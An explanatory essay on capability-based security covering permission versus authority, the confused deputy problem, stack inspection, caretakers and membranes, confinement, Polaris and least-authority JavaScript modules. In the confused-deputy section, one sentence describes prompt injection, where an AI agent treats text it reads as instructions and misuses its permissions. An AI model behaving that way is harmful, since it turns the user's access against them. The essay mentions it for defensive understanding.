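Bob's EA is {Alice, L}. It excludes the password file, P, because Alice writes the same things to P at the same times whatever Bob does. The analyst can establish this by reading her code, so BA is also {Alice, L}. TA does not depend on her code. It is {Alice, L, P} because Bob may call Alice and she may write to both files. An administrator who wants to let Bob write to the log but prevent him from affecting the password file would therefore approve the arrangement using BA and reject it using TA.

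Suppose the system's rules change so that Alice could hand Bob her references to L and P. Miller lists four ways for Bob to have a reference to an object in an object-capability system. He may hold it from the start, create the object himself, receive the reference when someone creates him, or receive it in a message from someone who already has it. Alice could now send Bob her references in a message, so TP becomes {Alice, L, P}. EP and BP remain {Alice} because her code never sends them.

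TP now happens to include everything Bob can affect, but it isn't a safe test in general. In the original example, Bob could affect L, which TP did not include.

The third case uses the original rules again, with an update that makes Alice write Bob's text to P on request. Bob's permissions do not change, but EA becomes {Alice, L, P}. The table shows all three cases, assuming the analyst has checked the updated code.

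| Set | Original system | Alice could hand on references | Alice writes to P on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| EP | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| BP | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| TP | Alice | Alice, L, P | Alice |
| EA | Alice, L | Alice, L | Alice, L, P |
| BA | Alice, L | Alice, L | Alice, L, P |
| TA | Alice, L, P | Alice, L, P | Alice, L, P |

An analyst who doesn't know about the update will still take BA to be {Alice, L}, which no longer includes everything Bob can affect. TA was larger than necessary for the old code, but it remains correct after the update because it never depended on that code. If the original model had included the coming update, P would have been in EA from the start. An analysis based on behaviour therefore has to either include future updates or be repeated after each one.

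### Calculating a behaviour-based bound

Miller names SCOLL, developed by Fred Spiessens, Yves Jaradin and Peter Van Roy, as a tool for calculating BA. In his thesis, Spiessens presents SCOLL as a language for describing how programs interact, along with SCOLLAR, a program that analyses the descriptions. The analyst specifies the system's rules, each subject's behaviour, who has access to what at the start, and the goals. In the worked example, the goals might be that Bob can never change P but can add text to L.

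SCOLLAR can check whether Alice's described behaviour guarantees the safety goal. It can also start from the goals and list ways to restrict the behaviour of the relied-upon programs so that they are safe but still do their jobs. The second use helps before anyone has written Alice's code, because the programmer can then use the bound on authority as a specification.

Spiessens keeps the problem finite by fixing the set of subjects and approximating their behaviour. An approximation is safe if it includes everything the real program might do, even if it includes more. The analyst must therefore assume that a wholly unknown program does anything the system's rules allow. The analyst can assume more limited behaviour only for relied-upon programs, and SCOLLAR's guarantee does not apply if one of them does something its description leaves out.

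Murray and Lowe (2007) instead define authority by causation in *Authority Analysis for Least Privilege Environments*. They describe a system in CSP, a mathematical language for processes that interact through events. One event causes another if the second is possible after the first but not without it. To find out whether Bob can cause a write to L, the analyst looks for a sequence of events that ends in the write and deletes Bob's events from it. If the write could no longer follow, Bob can cause it.

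Suppose A is the set of events Bob takes part in, e is the event of interest, and s is a sequence of earlier events. Bob can cause e if, for some s, the system can perform s followed by e, but not when the events in A are removed from s.

Murray and Lowe point out that this simple definition can miss authority when the description leaves a choice open. Suppose a description allows two versions of Alice, one that writes to the file only when Bob asks and one that writes without being asked. Because the description allows the write to happen without Bob, the simple test finds that he has no authority over it. But a programmer could build the first version, which would give Bob authority. Murray and Lowe therefore say that a subject has authority if it could cause the event in at least one version the description allows.

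Checking every version separately would be impractical, but software can run an equivalent test automatically. The test compares two copies of the system, one with the suspect's events and one without them, and checks whether the second can fail to continue as the first did. This test and an ordinary safety check were both run on the standard confused deputy case, in which a user gets a compiler to overwrite a billing file that the user has no permission to write to. The safety check correctly showed that the user could never obtain that permission. The authority test showed that the user could still cause the overwrite, and it produced the sequence of events responsible.

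In the model, the user may attempt any operation on any file or program, so the analysis allows for unknown code. But the compiler behaves exactly as described.

The test can also report authority that a subject doesn't have. In the worked example, Bob might send some text, which Alice adds to L before making her scheduled write to P. Deleting Bob's message makes the rest of this sequence impossible, because Alice adds text to L only when she receives some. Murray and Lowe's definition therefore counts Bob as able to cause the write to P, although Alice would have made it on schedule anyway. This is a safe error, but it means their test would reject an arrangement that BA accepts.

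### The 2016 formalisation and later work

Miller described his seven sets in prose. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), by Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, including Miller and Toby Murray, gives formal definitions for a small object-oriented programming language. As Koepe restates them, the definitions start from three sets of future states: those the actual program can reach, those a description of its behaviour allows, and all those the language's rules allow. The last set corresponds to Miller's topology-based bound, though Koepe calls it "maximal".

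To bound Bob's permissions, the analyst finds what he would have permission to invoke in each state in one of these sets and combines the results. The analyst bounds his authority in the same way, using the objects he could change in each state. Neither bound includes objects created after the start.

Koepe's version makes explicit that a program must satisfy the description used to calculate a behaviour-based bound for that bound to include everything that can actually happen. In the worked example, the old bound on Bob's authority no longer applies because the updated Alice doesn't fit the description that she writes to P only on a schedule. Unknown code needs no description, because the analyst can assume it may do anything the language permits. However, the language must prevent programs from communicating through global variables or calling objects for which they have no reference. Otherwise,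 unknown code may affect objects outside even the loosest bound.

Koepe also describes research on whether languages provide the guarantees that such bounds need. Sergio Maffeis and colleagues proved that if a language properly enforces capabilities, any change one object makes to another's authority cannot exceed the first object's own authority. Dominique Devriese and colleagues argued that existing formal definitions of capability languages did not capture everything the languages guarantee, and so were not sufficient to verify actual applications. They proposed a stronger definition.

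*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) limits authority by defining which actions are valid, which reduces the need to predict what an intermediary will do. Each request begins with a set of privileges, C₀, and each later step may use only privileges from that set. An action that uses a privilege outside C₀ is invalid, even if the program handling the request holds that privilege itself. This rule comes from earlier work, and the paper adds a restriction on the kinds of executions through which the original authority may continue.

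In the worked example, Alice could add Bob's text to L only if his request carried the right to do so. She could not use her own right to P on his behalf, even after the faulty update. No one would need to check Alice's code for this kind of misuse, but something would have to enforce the rule at every step and correctly identify the request behind each action. The rule would also stop the office computer's records service from using its own right to the address file to carry out the form program's requests, because those requests do not carry that right.

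## The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program that misuses its own permissions at someone else's request. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what Hardy called a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The events happened about eleven years earlier, and Hardy changed only inessential details.

### The compiler and the billing file

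Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. Hardy's team had changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the team gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

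SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. The bills disappeared in four steps:

1. A user who had learned BILL's name started the compiler and gave BILL as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and opened the file.
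4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing information.

| | Files it had permission to write to | Files it had authority to change |
|---|---|---|
| User | The user's own files | The user's own files, and files in SYSX through the compiler |
| Compiler | Files in SYSX, and the user's files while running for that user | The same files |

Every access check worked as designed. The user was allowed to run the compiler, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. If the user had tried to open BILL himself, the operating system would have refused. But the compiler made the request, and no rule required the system to check the user's permissions as well.

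Hardy considered several repairs to the compiler. The compiler could refuse any file in another directory, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse files in SYSX, but the name "SYSX" did not exist when the programmer wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to change the compiler for each new one. Hardy concluded that the output code was correct when the programmer wrote it and became wrong when the team added the licence. To notice this, the team would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote to a file.

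The licence was also broader than necessary, because the compiler had to write to only one file in SYSX, STAT. A licence for STAT alone would have protected the bills, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file. Hardy warns anyone looking for a solution without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. Removing more permissions cannot protect STAT, because the compiler has to write to it to do its job.

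### Naming joined to permission

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having rights from two sources, the licence and the user who started it. It needed the licence to write statistics and the user's rights to write debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which it meant to use. The argument that capabilities solve this has three premises:

1. The user's request contained the name of a file but no right to use it.
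2. The operating system applied the compiler's own rights to that name.
3. If a reference both names a file and carries the right to use it, the user can refer the compiler only to files he has a right to use himself.

The second premise describes ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a door that opens automatically for anyone permitted to enter. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it supplies the file's name but no credentials, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under. The paper uses "authority" to mean a subject's ability to access a resource, which is closer to what Miller later called permission.

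A system can remove ambient authority and still keep names separate from rights. With ordinary keys, for example, people choose which key to use, but they can also point to a door whose key they don't have. The third premise rules this out by requiring that nobody can refer to a resource without also passing on the right to use it. Miller and colleagues argue that no access control list system can have this property. The list is kept with the file and refers to subjects, so subjects need a separate way to refer to the file. A capability is held by the subject and refers to the file, so it can both identify the file and give the right to use it.

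Two Unix commands for copying a file show the difference. When someone types `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) passes `cp` the two file names. `cp` then opens the files itself, so it must already have the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are references to open files. `cat` needs only the right to read one file and write to the other. Ordinary Unix systems run both commands with all the user's rights, so `cat` has far more than it needs.

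Hardy's solution resembles `cat`. The compiler permanently holds a capability for STAT, and each user passes it a capability for the debugging file. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, gives a Unix version in which a launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has only the user's rights and the user names BILL as the debugging file, the launcher's attempt to open it fails before the compiler is involved.

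This arrangement also protects the user from the compiler. On Tymshare's system, running the compiler gave it the user's rights, so a malicious compiler could have damaged any of his files. Hardy calls this companion problem the Trojan horse. If the compiler gets only the debugging file from the user, that is the only one of the user's files it can damage.

### Checking the original requester's rights

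Access control lists might also solve the problem if the system checked the user's rights as well as the compiler's. The systems that run Java and .NET programs do something similar, called stack inspection, which *Stack Inspection* (Fournet and Gordon, 2002) analyses. Before trusted code uses a protected resource, it calls a system check that allows access only if every function in the chain of calls leading to the request has the necessary permission. In Hardy's case, such a check would have stopped the user from overwriting BILL.

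But it would also have stopped the compiler from writing to STAT, because the user had no right to that file either. Fournet and Gordon give a similar example, in which a trusted function that handles screen output must also write to a log file. When an applet, a program with few rights, calls the function, the check blocks the log entry because applets may not write to files.

Stack inspection therefore includes an override, which lets trusted code take responsibility for using a permission regardless of its callers' rights. The compiler's programmer could use the override when writing to STAT and leave it out when writing to the debugging file. This protects both files, but only if the programmer puts the override in the right place.

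Tymshare tried something similar, a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its own rights and the user's. If the compiler used the user's rights when it tried to open BILL, the request would properly fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sets of rights, and the system had rights other than file access. Hardy could find no obvious way to generalise the call. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, and the last version he wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

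Stack inspection can also miss a requester who has influenced the choice of file. In another of Fournet and Gordon's examples, a trusted function calls an applet's function to get a file name, then displays that file. The applet's function has finished by the time the file is opened, so it is no longer in the chain and the check does not cover it. The applet can therefore make the trusted function display a secret file.

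*Authorizing Applications in Singularity* (Wobber, Yumerefendi and colleagues, 2007) describes access control lists that can take into account how a program was started. In Singularity, an experimental operating system from Microsoft Research, each process (a running program) has a name that records this history. For example, `login@andrew + shell + cat` means that the user Andrew logged in at the console and started a shell, which started `cat`. Each list contains patterns that the system compares with the whole name. A file's owner can therefore let Andrew use the file through one program but not another, or only when he is physically at the machine.

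Suppose Hardy's compiler ran on Singularity. BILL's list could exclude the compiler, but STAT's list would have to allow it. If a user named STAT as the debugging file, the request would come from the same process, under the same name, as a genuine request to save statistics, so the list would allow both.

The programmer could solve this by moving the statistics code to a separate process and allowing only that process to write to STAT. The compiler would send it statistics but have no right to open STAT itself, so a user who named STAT would get an error. Wobber and colleagues recommend separate processes for many programs that need more than one identity. They gave each process a single name that cannot change. They expected this to make some applications harder to write but to reduce the misuse of rights from several sources.

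A name does not always include the full history, because trusted services that run independently of their callers, such as file servers, can drop the earlier part of theirs. When such a service makes a request, only the service's name is checked against the access control list, so the decision cannot depend on which user prompted the request. Singularity has a restricted way to delegate rights over a particular communication channel, which can help in some of these cases.

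*ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, makes the broader claim that access control lists cannot make correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two parties, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. In cross-site request forgery, one of its examples, a malicious web page might make a visitor's browser send his bank an order to pay the attacker. The browser automatically attaches the cookie that shows the visitor is logged in, so the bank treats the order as his. The claim is convincing for lists that consider only who sent the latest request, but too strong for lists like Singularity's, which keep some of the history.

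Another objection is that capabilities make no difference. In 2022, a correspondent signing himself David told Karp on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list that the argument was "spurious". He reasoned that under either system an intelligent deputy would use only the user's privileges and a confused one would use its own. But the compiler also needed its own privileges to write to STAT, and before the new system call it had no way to choose between those and the user's.

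David's point is stronger where a program can choose which rights to use, as with stack inspection, because a careful programmer can then write a safe deputy without capabilities. The defaults still differ, though. If the user passes the compiler an open file, writing to it in the ordinary way uses the right the user supplied, but if he passes a name, the programmer has to remember to open the file with the user's rights.

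### Confused deputies in capability systems

In *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list discussion from July 2026, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that a capability system cannot contain a confused deputy. William Leslie replied that it can. A deputy could keep its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. For example, the compiler might hold capabilities for STAT and BILL and look them up by name. If it accepted the name "BILL" from a user as the place for debugging output, it would overwrite the bills as before. Leslie added that a deputy avoids this by using a capability the client provides, because the client must already have authority to use that resource.

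Miller and colleagues had recognised this limit in 2003, writing that removing ambient authority helps programmers avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee that they will. A program that holds several keys and tries each one until the door opens is still at risk, even if it can tell the keys apart. To be safe, it has to keep track of what each key is for.

In the 2026 discussion, Miller said that a deputy is not vulnerable if it refers to resources only through capabilities, but that many normal deputies do not meet this severe restriction. He thought most of them were safe anyway. His rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably safe if it does not use rights amplification, which means combining capabilities to get access that none of them gives alone. Karp had wanted a formal proof, and found what he was looking for in Spiessens's thesis.

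In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk examined the question in a small programming language where every memory location has an owner and every piece of code runs with a fixed level of rights. They considered a location safe from a confused deputy attack if the attacker's code makes no difference to the value that ends up there, or if the attacker could have written that value there directly. By this definition, capabilities prevent the attack on the compiler, because the attacker cannot pass the compiler a reference to a location he may not write to.

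Capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack. In one example, the deputy copies a value from a location the attacker controls to a protected location, so the attacker chooses what is written but not where. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a website to pass harmful commands to its database. In another example, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value set by the attacker. The deputy uses its own reference in both examples, so restricting which references the attacker may pass stops neither attack. Prompt injection is a modern case in which an AI agent treats text it reads as instructions and misuses its permissions as a result.

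Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent all confused deputy attacks if neither the deputy's code nor the memory initially contains references to the protected locations. They admit that this restriction would make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's compiler, for instance, could not keep a reference to STAT.

Their alternative labels each value with the least trusted source that affected it, and blocks writes to a protected location if the attacker could have influenced the value. The full version also tracks influence through decisions, such as the choice between 41 and 42. It prevents every attack in their language without restricting what the deputy holds, but adds work while the program runs.

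Some influence is legitimate, however. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the story, the compiler charges for each use, and a user can change his bill by submitting a longer program. A ban on all influence would stop the compiler from recording the charge. They therefore let programmers mark code as "endorsed", meaning that it deliberately acts on someone else's behalf, and endorsed code is exempt from the check. Someone still has to decide which code to exempt, and that code could contain errors.

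Whether these results count against capabilities depends partly on how "confused deputy" is defined. Karp defines it as a deputy that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else". The attacker in the copying example doesn't designate the protected location, so this would not be a confused deputy in Karp's sense. Joining names to permissions stops a requester from pointing a deputy at a resource he has no right to use, provided the deputy uses the reference he supplies. It does not protect against harmful values, so a program that accepts them needs some other check.

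The name "confused deputy" may add to the disagreement. Miller told Karp that the attack has nothing to do with confusing the deputy, and Hardy's compiler ran its code correctly. In an earlier discussion, *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, Miller (2019) gave "co-mingled authority" as another name, which better describes a program that cannot keep its own rights apart from its user's. He knew of no automated tool for finding likely cases, and suspected this was because most formal models of access control cannot express the problem.

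### One form of excess authority

The confused deputy is one of the many forms of excess authority that Miller had in mind in his August 2026 reply to Nicol, so the test is whether the user can do more than someone meant him to. The fault in Hardy's case was that a customer could use the compiler to replace the contents of STAT or BILL with debugging output. Comparing the customer's authority with his permissions would not reveal this fault, because he also caused a change to STAT whenever he ran the compiler normally. He had no permission to write to STAT then either, but the team wanted that change to happen.

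By this standard, the attacks that Rajani and colleagues describe are also cases of excess authority, whether or not they involve a confused deputy. The attacker can change a protected value that nobody meant him to change, and it matters little to the owner whether he does so by choosing where the program writes or what it writes.

Excess authority can also arise when an intermediary does exactly what its programmer wrote it to do. Suppose the web server in Karp's example has only one page. The site's owner trusts the file's access control list and saves next month's prices in a part of the page that browsers do not display. Anyone who looks at the page's source can then read them.

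The visitor has not named a file or sent the server any misleading data. The server has used its permission for the purpose the owner gave it, and its code contains no error. But visitors can see prices the owner meant to keep secret. Replacing the access control list with a capability would not help, because the server would use the capability to read the same file and send the same contents. The owner has to take the prices out of the file or change what the server sends.

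## Intermediaries that pass on less than they hold

Hardy's compiler gave its users more authority than anyone intended, but an intermediary can also give a program less authority than direct access to a resource would. The office computer's records service could write anything to the address file, but it carries out only changes of address, so those are the only changes the form program can cause there. Capability programmers call this attenuation, which means using an intermediary to pass on less authority than one holds.

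Object-capability systems depend on attenuation because a reference gives its holder full and permanent use of an object. If Alice gives Bob a reference to a file, she cannot mark it "read only" or "until Friday". *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) shows how she can impose either limit by giving him a reference to a small program instead. The paper's examples need only the features of a system that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966.

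### Read-only views

Suppose Alice holds a reference to the minutes of a meeting. She wants Bob, a program that prints documents, to read the file without being able to change it. She creates an object with a single operation and gives Bob a reference to that object:

```
make_reader(file):
    return an object that accepts one request:
        read():  return file.read()
```

Programmers call a restricted view like this a facet. If Alice had given Bob the file, he would have had permission to invoke it and authority to read and change it. She gave him the facet instead, so he has permission to invoke the facet but not the file. This gives him authority to read the file but not to change it.

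The facet holds an ordinary reference to the file, so the access graph contains a path from Bob to everything the file can do. The facet's code prevents Bob from changing the file because it never sends a write request.

The technique also works on systems without capabilities. On Unix, Alice could run a process that reads requests from a socket, a communication channel that Bob can write to. The process would open the file with her permissions and ignore everything except read requests.

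### Access that can be switched off

David Redell described a second pattern, the caretaker, in his 1974 doctoral thesis. Suppose Alice wants Bob to have full use of a project folder, but only until the project ends. She puts a forwarder in front of the folder and keeps the switch:

```
make_caretaker(target):
    enabled = true

    caretaker, on any request:
        if enabled, pass the request to target and return the answer
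        otherwise, refuse

    gate:
        enable():   enabled = true
        disable():  enabled = false

    return caretaker and gate
```

Alice gives Bob the caretaker. While `enabled` is true, he can do anything with the folder that Alice could do. When she calls `disable()`, the caretaker rejects his next request. Bob still has permission to invoke the caretaker, so no permission has changed, but he can no longer affect the folder through it.

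The caretaker solves part of the problem Saltzer and Schroeder described, in which Doe gives Smith a capability and then cannot cancel the copies Smith makes. If Doe gives Smith a caretaker instead, every copy leads to the same forwarder, and Doe can switch them all off at once without knowing who holds them. He can also make one caretaker for each person and cut people off separately. But Doe has to create the caretaker before he shares the file, and he cannot take back anything Smith has already read.

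### Forwarders that wrap what passes through them

A caretaker can leak direct references. Suppose Bob uses the caretaker to open a file called "budget" in the folder. The folder returns a direct reference to the file, and the caretaker passes it to Bob. That reference will still work after Alice switches off the caretaker.

A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that crosses it in another forwarder:

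```
wrap(x):
    if x is plain data, return x
    return a forwarder which, on any request:
        if not enabled, refuse
        wrap everything sent with the request
        pass the request to x
        wrap the answer and return it
```

When Bob opens the budget, he gets a forwarder to it, and when he opens something through that forwarder, he gets another. All the forwarders share one switch. The membrane also wraps the references Bob sends. Otherwise he could give the folder a reference to himself, and the folder could use it to send him direct references later. Plain data such as text and numbers passes through unwrapped, because wrapping it could not take back what Bob has already read.

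The table compares Bob's position before and after Alice tries to cut him off, assuming that he has already opened the budget.

| What Alice gave Bob | Bob's permissions before | Bob's authority before | Bob's permissions after | Bob's authority after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The folder | Folder, budget | Full use of the folder and its files | Folder, budget | Full use of the folder and its files |
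| A caretaker | Caretaker, budget | Full use of the folder and its files | Caretaker, budget | Full use of the budget only |
| A membrane | Forwarders to the folder and budget | Full use of the folder and its files | Forwarders to the folder and budget | None |

Bob's permissions stay the same in every row, so an analyst who compared them before and after would conclude that Alice had revoked nothing.

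### The "proofs" that capabilities cannot do this

Miller and Shapiro argue that researchers made this mistake for years. They quote a 2001 paper by Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell, which states that "revocation is infeasible" in capability systems modelled as unforgeable references. Redell had published the caretaker 27 years earlier. As far as Miller and Shapiro knew, nobody who made such a claim had pointed to a flaw in his reasoning.

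Their explanation is that the later analysts examined only permissions. Bob never had permission to invoke the folder, so by the analysts' reasoning he had no access for Alice to revoke. They were right that Alice cannot take a reference away from Bob, but they treated this as proof that she cannot end his access.

The same gap affects investigations. In 1984, Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. In Alice's case, the list would include the caretaker but not Bob. Miller and Shapiro point out that this failure can occur without malice or accident, because "it need only include subjects following security best practices". An officer therefore learns less from a list of permissions as programmers use intermediaries to limit authority more carefully.

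The other disputed claim was about confinement. In 1973, Lampson asked how a customer could use a program from an untrusted supplier without it leaking the customer's data. Miller and Shapiro compare the solution to buying a pocket calculator. A customer can enter private figures without worrying that the manufacturer will see them, because the calculator has no wires coming out of it.

In their version, Max sells a calculator program and Cassie wants to use it:

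1. Max gives his code, as plain text, to a factory-making program that both of them rely on.
2. The program returns a factory that contains Max's code and no references to anything else.
3. Cassie checks that Max has sent her a genuine factory of this kind.
4. She uses the factory to create a calculator, and supplies all the references it starts with.

Max supplied no references, so the calculator cannot reach him unless Cassie provides a way. Max is protected too, because Cassie can run his code but not read it.

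Many researchers believed capabilities could not achieve this because they thought of capabilities as discretionary, meaning that whoever creates an object may let anyone use it. But in an object-capability system, Alice can send Bob a reference to an object she created only if she already has a reference to Bob. The calculator can create any number of objects, but it cannot send any of them to Max.

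### One-way communication

Confinement also lets Cassie control how two programs communicate. Military systems often let a subject with "secret" clearance send information to one with "top secret" clearance but prohibit the reverse. In 1984, Earl Boebert argued that ordinary capability systems could not enforce such a rule, because the lower subject could send the higher one a capability along the permitted route, and the higher subject could use it to send information back. Later papers cited this as an established limit, although in 2003 Boebert described his paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

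Miller and Shapiro's answer is a "data diode". Cassie creates two confined programs, Q and Bond, and a variable that holds a whole number. Q gets a function that sets the number, and Bond gets a function that reads it. The two programs have no other connection. Q's function accepts only whole numbers, so it rejects any capability Q tries to send. Q cannot even read back the number it has just written.

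The access graph alone supports Boebert's claim, since Q can invoke the writing function, which shares a variable with the function Bond can invoke. A program in that position could pass on a capability, but Cassie wrote this one and knows that it does not. Miller and Shapiro describe the earlier results as failures of conservatism, because the analyses left out programs that could enforce the policy.

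These policies can also be combined without planning. Q might put a membrane around the writing function before passing it to a component that could contain errors. Q relies on his membrane and Cassie on her diode, and neither needs to know about the other's arrangement.

### What the argument relies on

These patterns limit Bob only if the intermediary does what its programmer believes it does. An error in a facet can restore the authority that the facet was supposed to remove. Miller's dissertation argues that this is still safer than adding each new policy to the operating system, because everyone depends on the operating system's code, whereas only Alice depends on her caretaker. The caretaker is also just a few lines long, so she has a reasonable chance of checking it.

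The platform must also prevent programs from interacting in any other way. In particular, Miller requires that a newly loaded program start with only the references its creator lists. Java does not meet this requirement, because code can always refer by name to certain system classes, some of which provide authority. Ordinary Unix programs can likewise make system calls that the program starting them did not grant.

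Confinement applies only to code that the customer starts herself. If Max runs the calculator on his own website, Cassie cannot tell what it is connected to. She also cannot take away rights that a program already has. She can set up a closed environment whose participants may have no outside connections, but Max would have to supply a new program to join it. Like Miller's definition of authority, the argument does not cover covert channels, so a confined calculator might still leak figures through one.

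The argument also assumes that all the programs run on one platform that everybody relies on. Between machines that don't trust one another, a capability has to be a secret number, so anyone who can send numbers can send capabilities. If Q and Bond are on separate machines, Q can tell Bond all his secret keys, and Bond can then fully impersonate him. Miller says that nothing can prevent Boebert's attack in this setting, whether or not the system uses capabilities.

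Revocation is also less certain over a network. Alice can keep the caretaker on her own machine, but then all of Bob's requests have to pass through that machine. If she puts the caretaker on the folder's machine and the network fails, her instruction to disable it may never arrive. Miller's remedy is a "dead man's switch", which disables the caretaker if the two machines lose contact for longer than a set time. Bob can then keep access he should have lost, but only until that time runs out.

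### Granting access by choosing a file

Desktop users would not write a caretaker every time they opened a document, but they do show which file a program needs when they pick one in a dialog box. On a conventional desktop, this choice gives the program no new permission, because it can already open all the user's files. Similarly, the `cp` command can open all the user's files, even though its arguments name the ones it needs.

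A trusted file dialog makes the user's choice grant the access:

1. The program starts without permission to open any of the user's documents.
2. When the user chooses "Open", the program asks the desktop for a file.
3. The desktop displays a dialog box that the program does not control.
4. The user picks a file, and the desktop gives the program access to that file alone.

Before step 4, the program has permission only to request a dialog. Afterwards, it also has permission to use one file. The user takes no extra steps and sees no extra security questions. The dialog cannot protect the user if the program persuades them to pick the wrong file, so the authority the program ends up with still depends on the user's judgement as well as the desktop's code.

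CapDesk, a desktop that Miller and Marc Stiegler described in 2002, used this method. Both CapDesk and the small applications it ran were written in E, a programming language based on object capabilities. Double-clicking a file or dragging it onto an application granted access to it, just as choosing it in the dialog did.

But most people's programs were not written in E. *Polaris* (Stiegler, Karp and colleagues, 2006) describes a package that applied the idea to existing applications on Windows XP, using the operating system's own security mechanisms. The package, also called Polaris, ran each application under a separate user account that started with very few rights. When the user opened a spreadsheet in Excel, Polaris gave Excel's account access to that spreadsheet. Nobody had to change Excel, the spreadsheet or Windows.

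Ordinarily, a malicious macro in the spreadsheet could delete any of the user's files or email itself to the user's contacts. Under Polaris, it could damage only the spreadsheet. Stiegler and colleagues claimed that this protected so well against viruses that Polaris did not need to display security warnings. They also thought there was little danger in opening email attachments or using macros with Polaris. Microsoft was then planning to let people work without administrator rights, which would protect system files but do little for personal documents, the usual target of ransomware.

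Polaris could restrict Excel as a whole but could not divide authority among its parts, so a faulty mathematical function could still overwrite the spreadsheet. In an application written in E, the start-up code can give each module only the references it needs, and each module can do the same for its objects. Miller argues that these reductions multiply. As an illustration, if each application can affect a tenth of the user's files and each module can affect a tenth of its application's, a faulty module can affect only a hundredth of the user's files. Miller admits that nobody yet knows how to quantify the benefit.

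### The DarpaBrowser review and what stayed exposed

The same project built the DarpaBrowser, a web browser that ran under CapDesk. The browser's renderer, the part that turns a page's code into visible text and images, was a plug-in, and the browser had to remain safe even if the plug-in was malicious. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which sponsored the project, paid for a security review by David Wagner and Dean Tribble.

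Miller writes that the reviewers found many vulnerabilities. ERights' *What's New?*, the news page of the project that developed E, quotes their conclusion. They considered the browser a very difficult problem, "at or beyond the state of the art in security". They called the experiment a real success because E made it easier to build boundaries between components that distrust one another, but added that "many open questions remain". The review therefore supports the approach as a research direction more than it supports the DarpaBrowser as a secure product. Tribble had worked on E and written papers with Miller, so he was not a complete outsider.

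CapDesk left several things exposed by design. It needed all of the user's authority in order to divide it among applications, so an error in CapDesk could put everything at risk. Any program started outside CapDesk still had the user's full rights. Existing code libraries were also a weak point, so the developers restricted them by hand, a process they called taming. Miller says this gave them "some confidence, under some circumstances".

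Another problem with Polaris was that its applications still shared a Windows desktop. In *Cool Tech At RSA*, Shostack liked the system but linked to a 2004 mailing-list discussion of attacks on its isolation. He thought other Windows mechanisms, such as jobs or window stations, might prevent these attacks. Both limit how programs in one login session can affect each other, so the attacks probably used the shared desktop instead of file permissions.

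In Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview* about Chromium, the later open-source browser behind Google Chrome, a developer named Adam questioned whether the DarpaBrowser was right to try to limit what a compromised renderer could do while displaying an honest page. He said that this made the privileged part of the browser as complex as the renderer, and that it was unclear how much security it added.

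This objection applies to some intermediaries more than others. A caretaker forwards requests without interpreting them, so its code stays short however complicated the folder is. But an intermediary that has to distinguish a correctly displayed page from a false one needs a lot of code for interpreting web pages, and it may then contain as many errors as the program it is supposed to restrict.

### Least authority in JavaScript modules

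JavaScript programs now have much the same problem as the Windows desktop did. In *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps* (2026), a lecture for software developers, Van Cutsem cites a 2018 estimate by npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, that the average modern web application contained more than 1,000 modules and that 97% of its code came from npm. By default, each module can use everything the application can, including files on a server or login cookies in a browser. In 2025, a campaign called Shai-Hulud spread malware through npm packages, and GitHub published 69% more malware advisories that year than in 2024.

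Van Cutsem's main example is an application with a shared message log and two third-party modules, Alice and Bob. Alice should only add messages and Bob should only read them. If the application gives both modules the log itself, a malicious Bob has at least five ways to cause harm.

| What Bob could do | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Read a file of passwords with JavaScript's file functions | Load Bob in an environment without those functions |
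| Replace the built-in operation that adds items to lists, so that the log stays empty | Make the built-in operations unchangeable |
| Replace the log's own `write` function | Make the log's interface unchangeable |
| Empty the list that `read` returns, which is the log's only copy | Make `read` return a copy |
| Add false messages | Give Bob the `read` function alone |

The last step takes two lines:

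```
alice.start(log.write)
bob.start(log.read)
```

Each module receives one function, which works as a facet of the log. To make Bob's access temporary, the application can put a caretaker in front of `read`. Bob can still read everything in the log, so Alice must not write passwords to it. If Bob also has network access, he can send the messages to anyone.

The other steps are necessary because facets work only if modules have no other way to interact. JavaScript already prevents programs from forging references and lets functions keep variables private. The application's developers have to do the rest, including removing shared variables that any module can change and powerful functions that any module can call.

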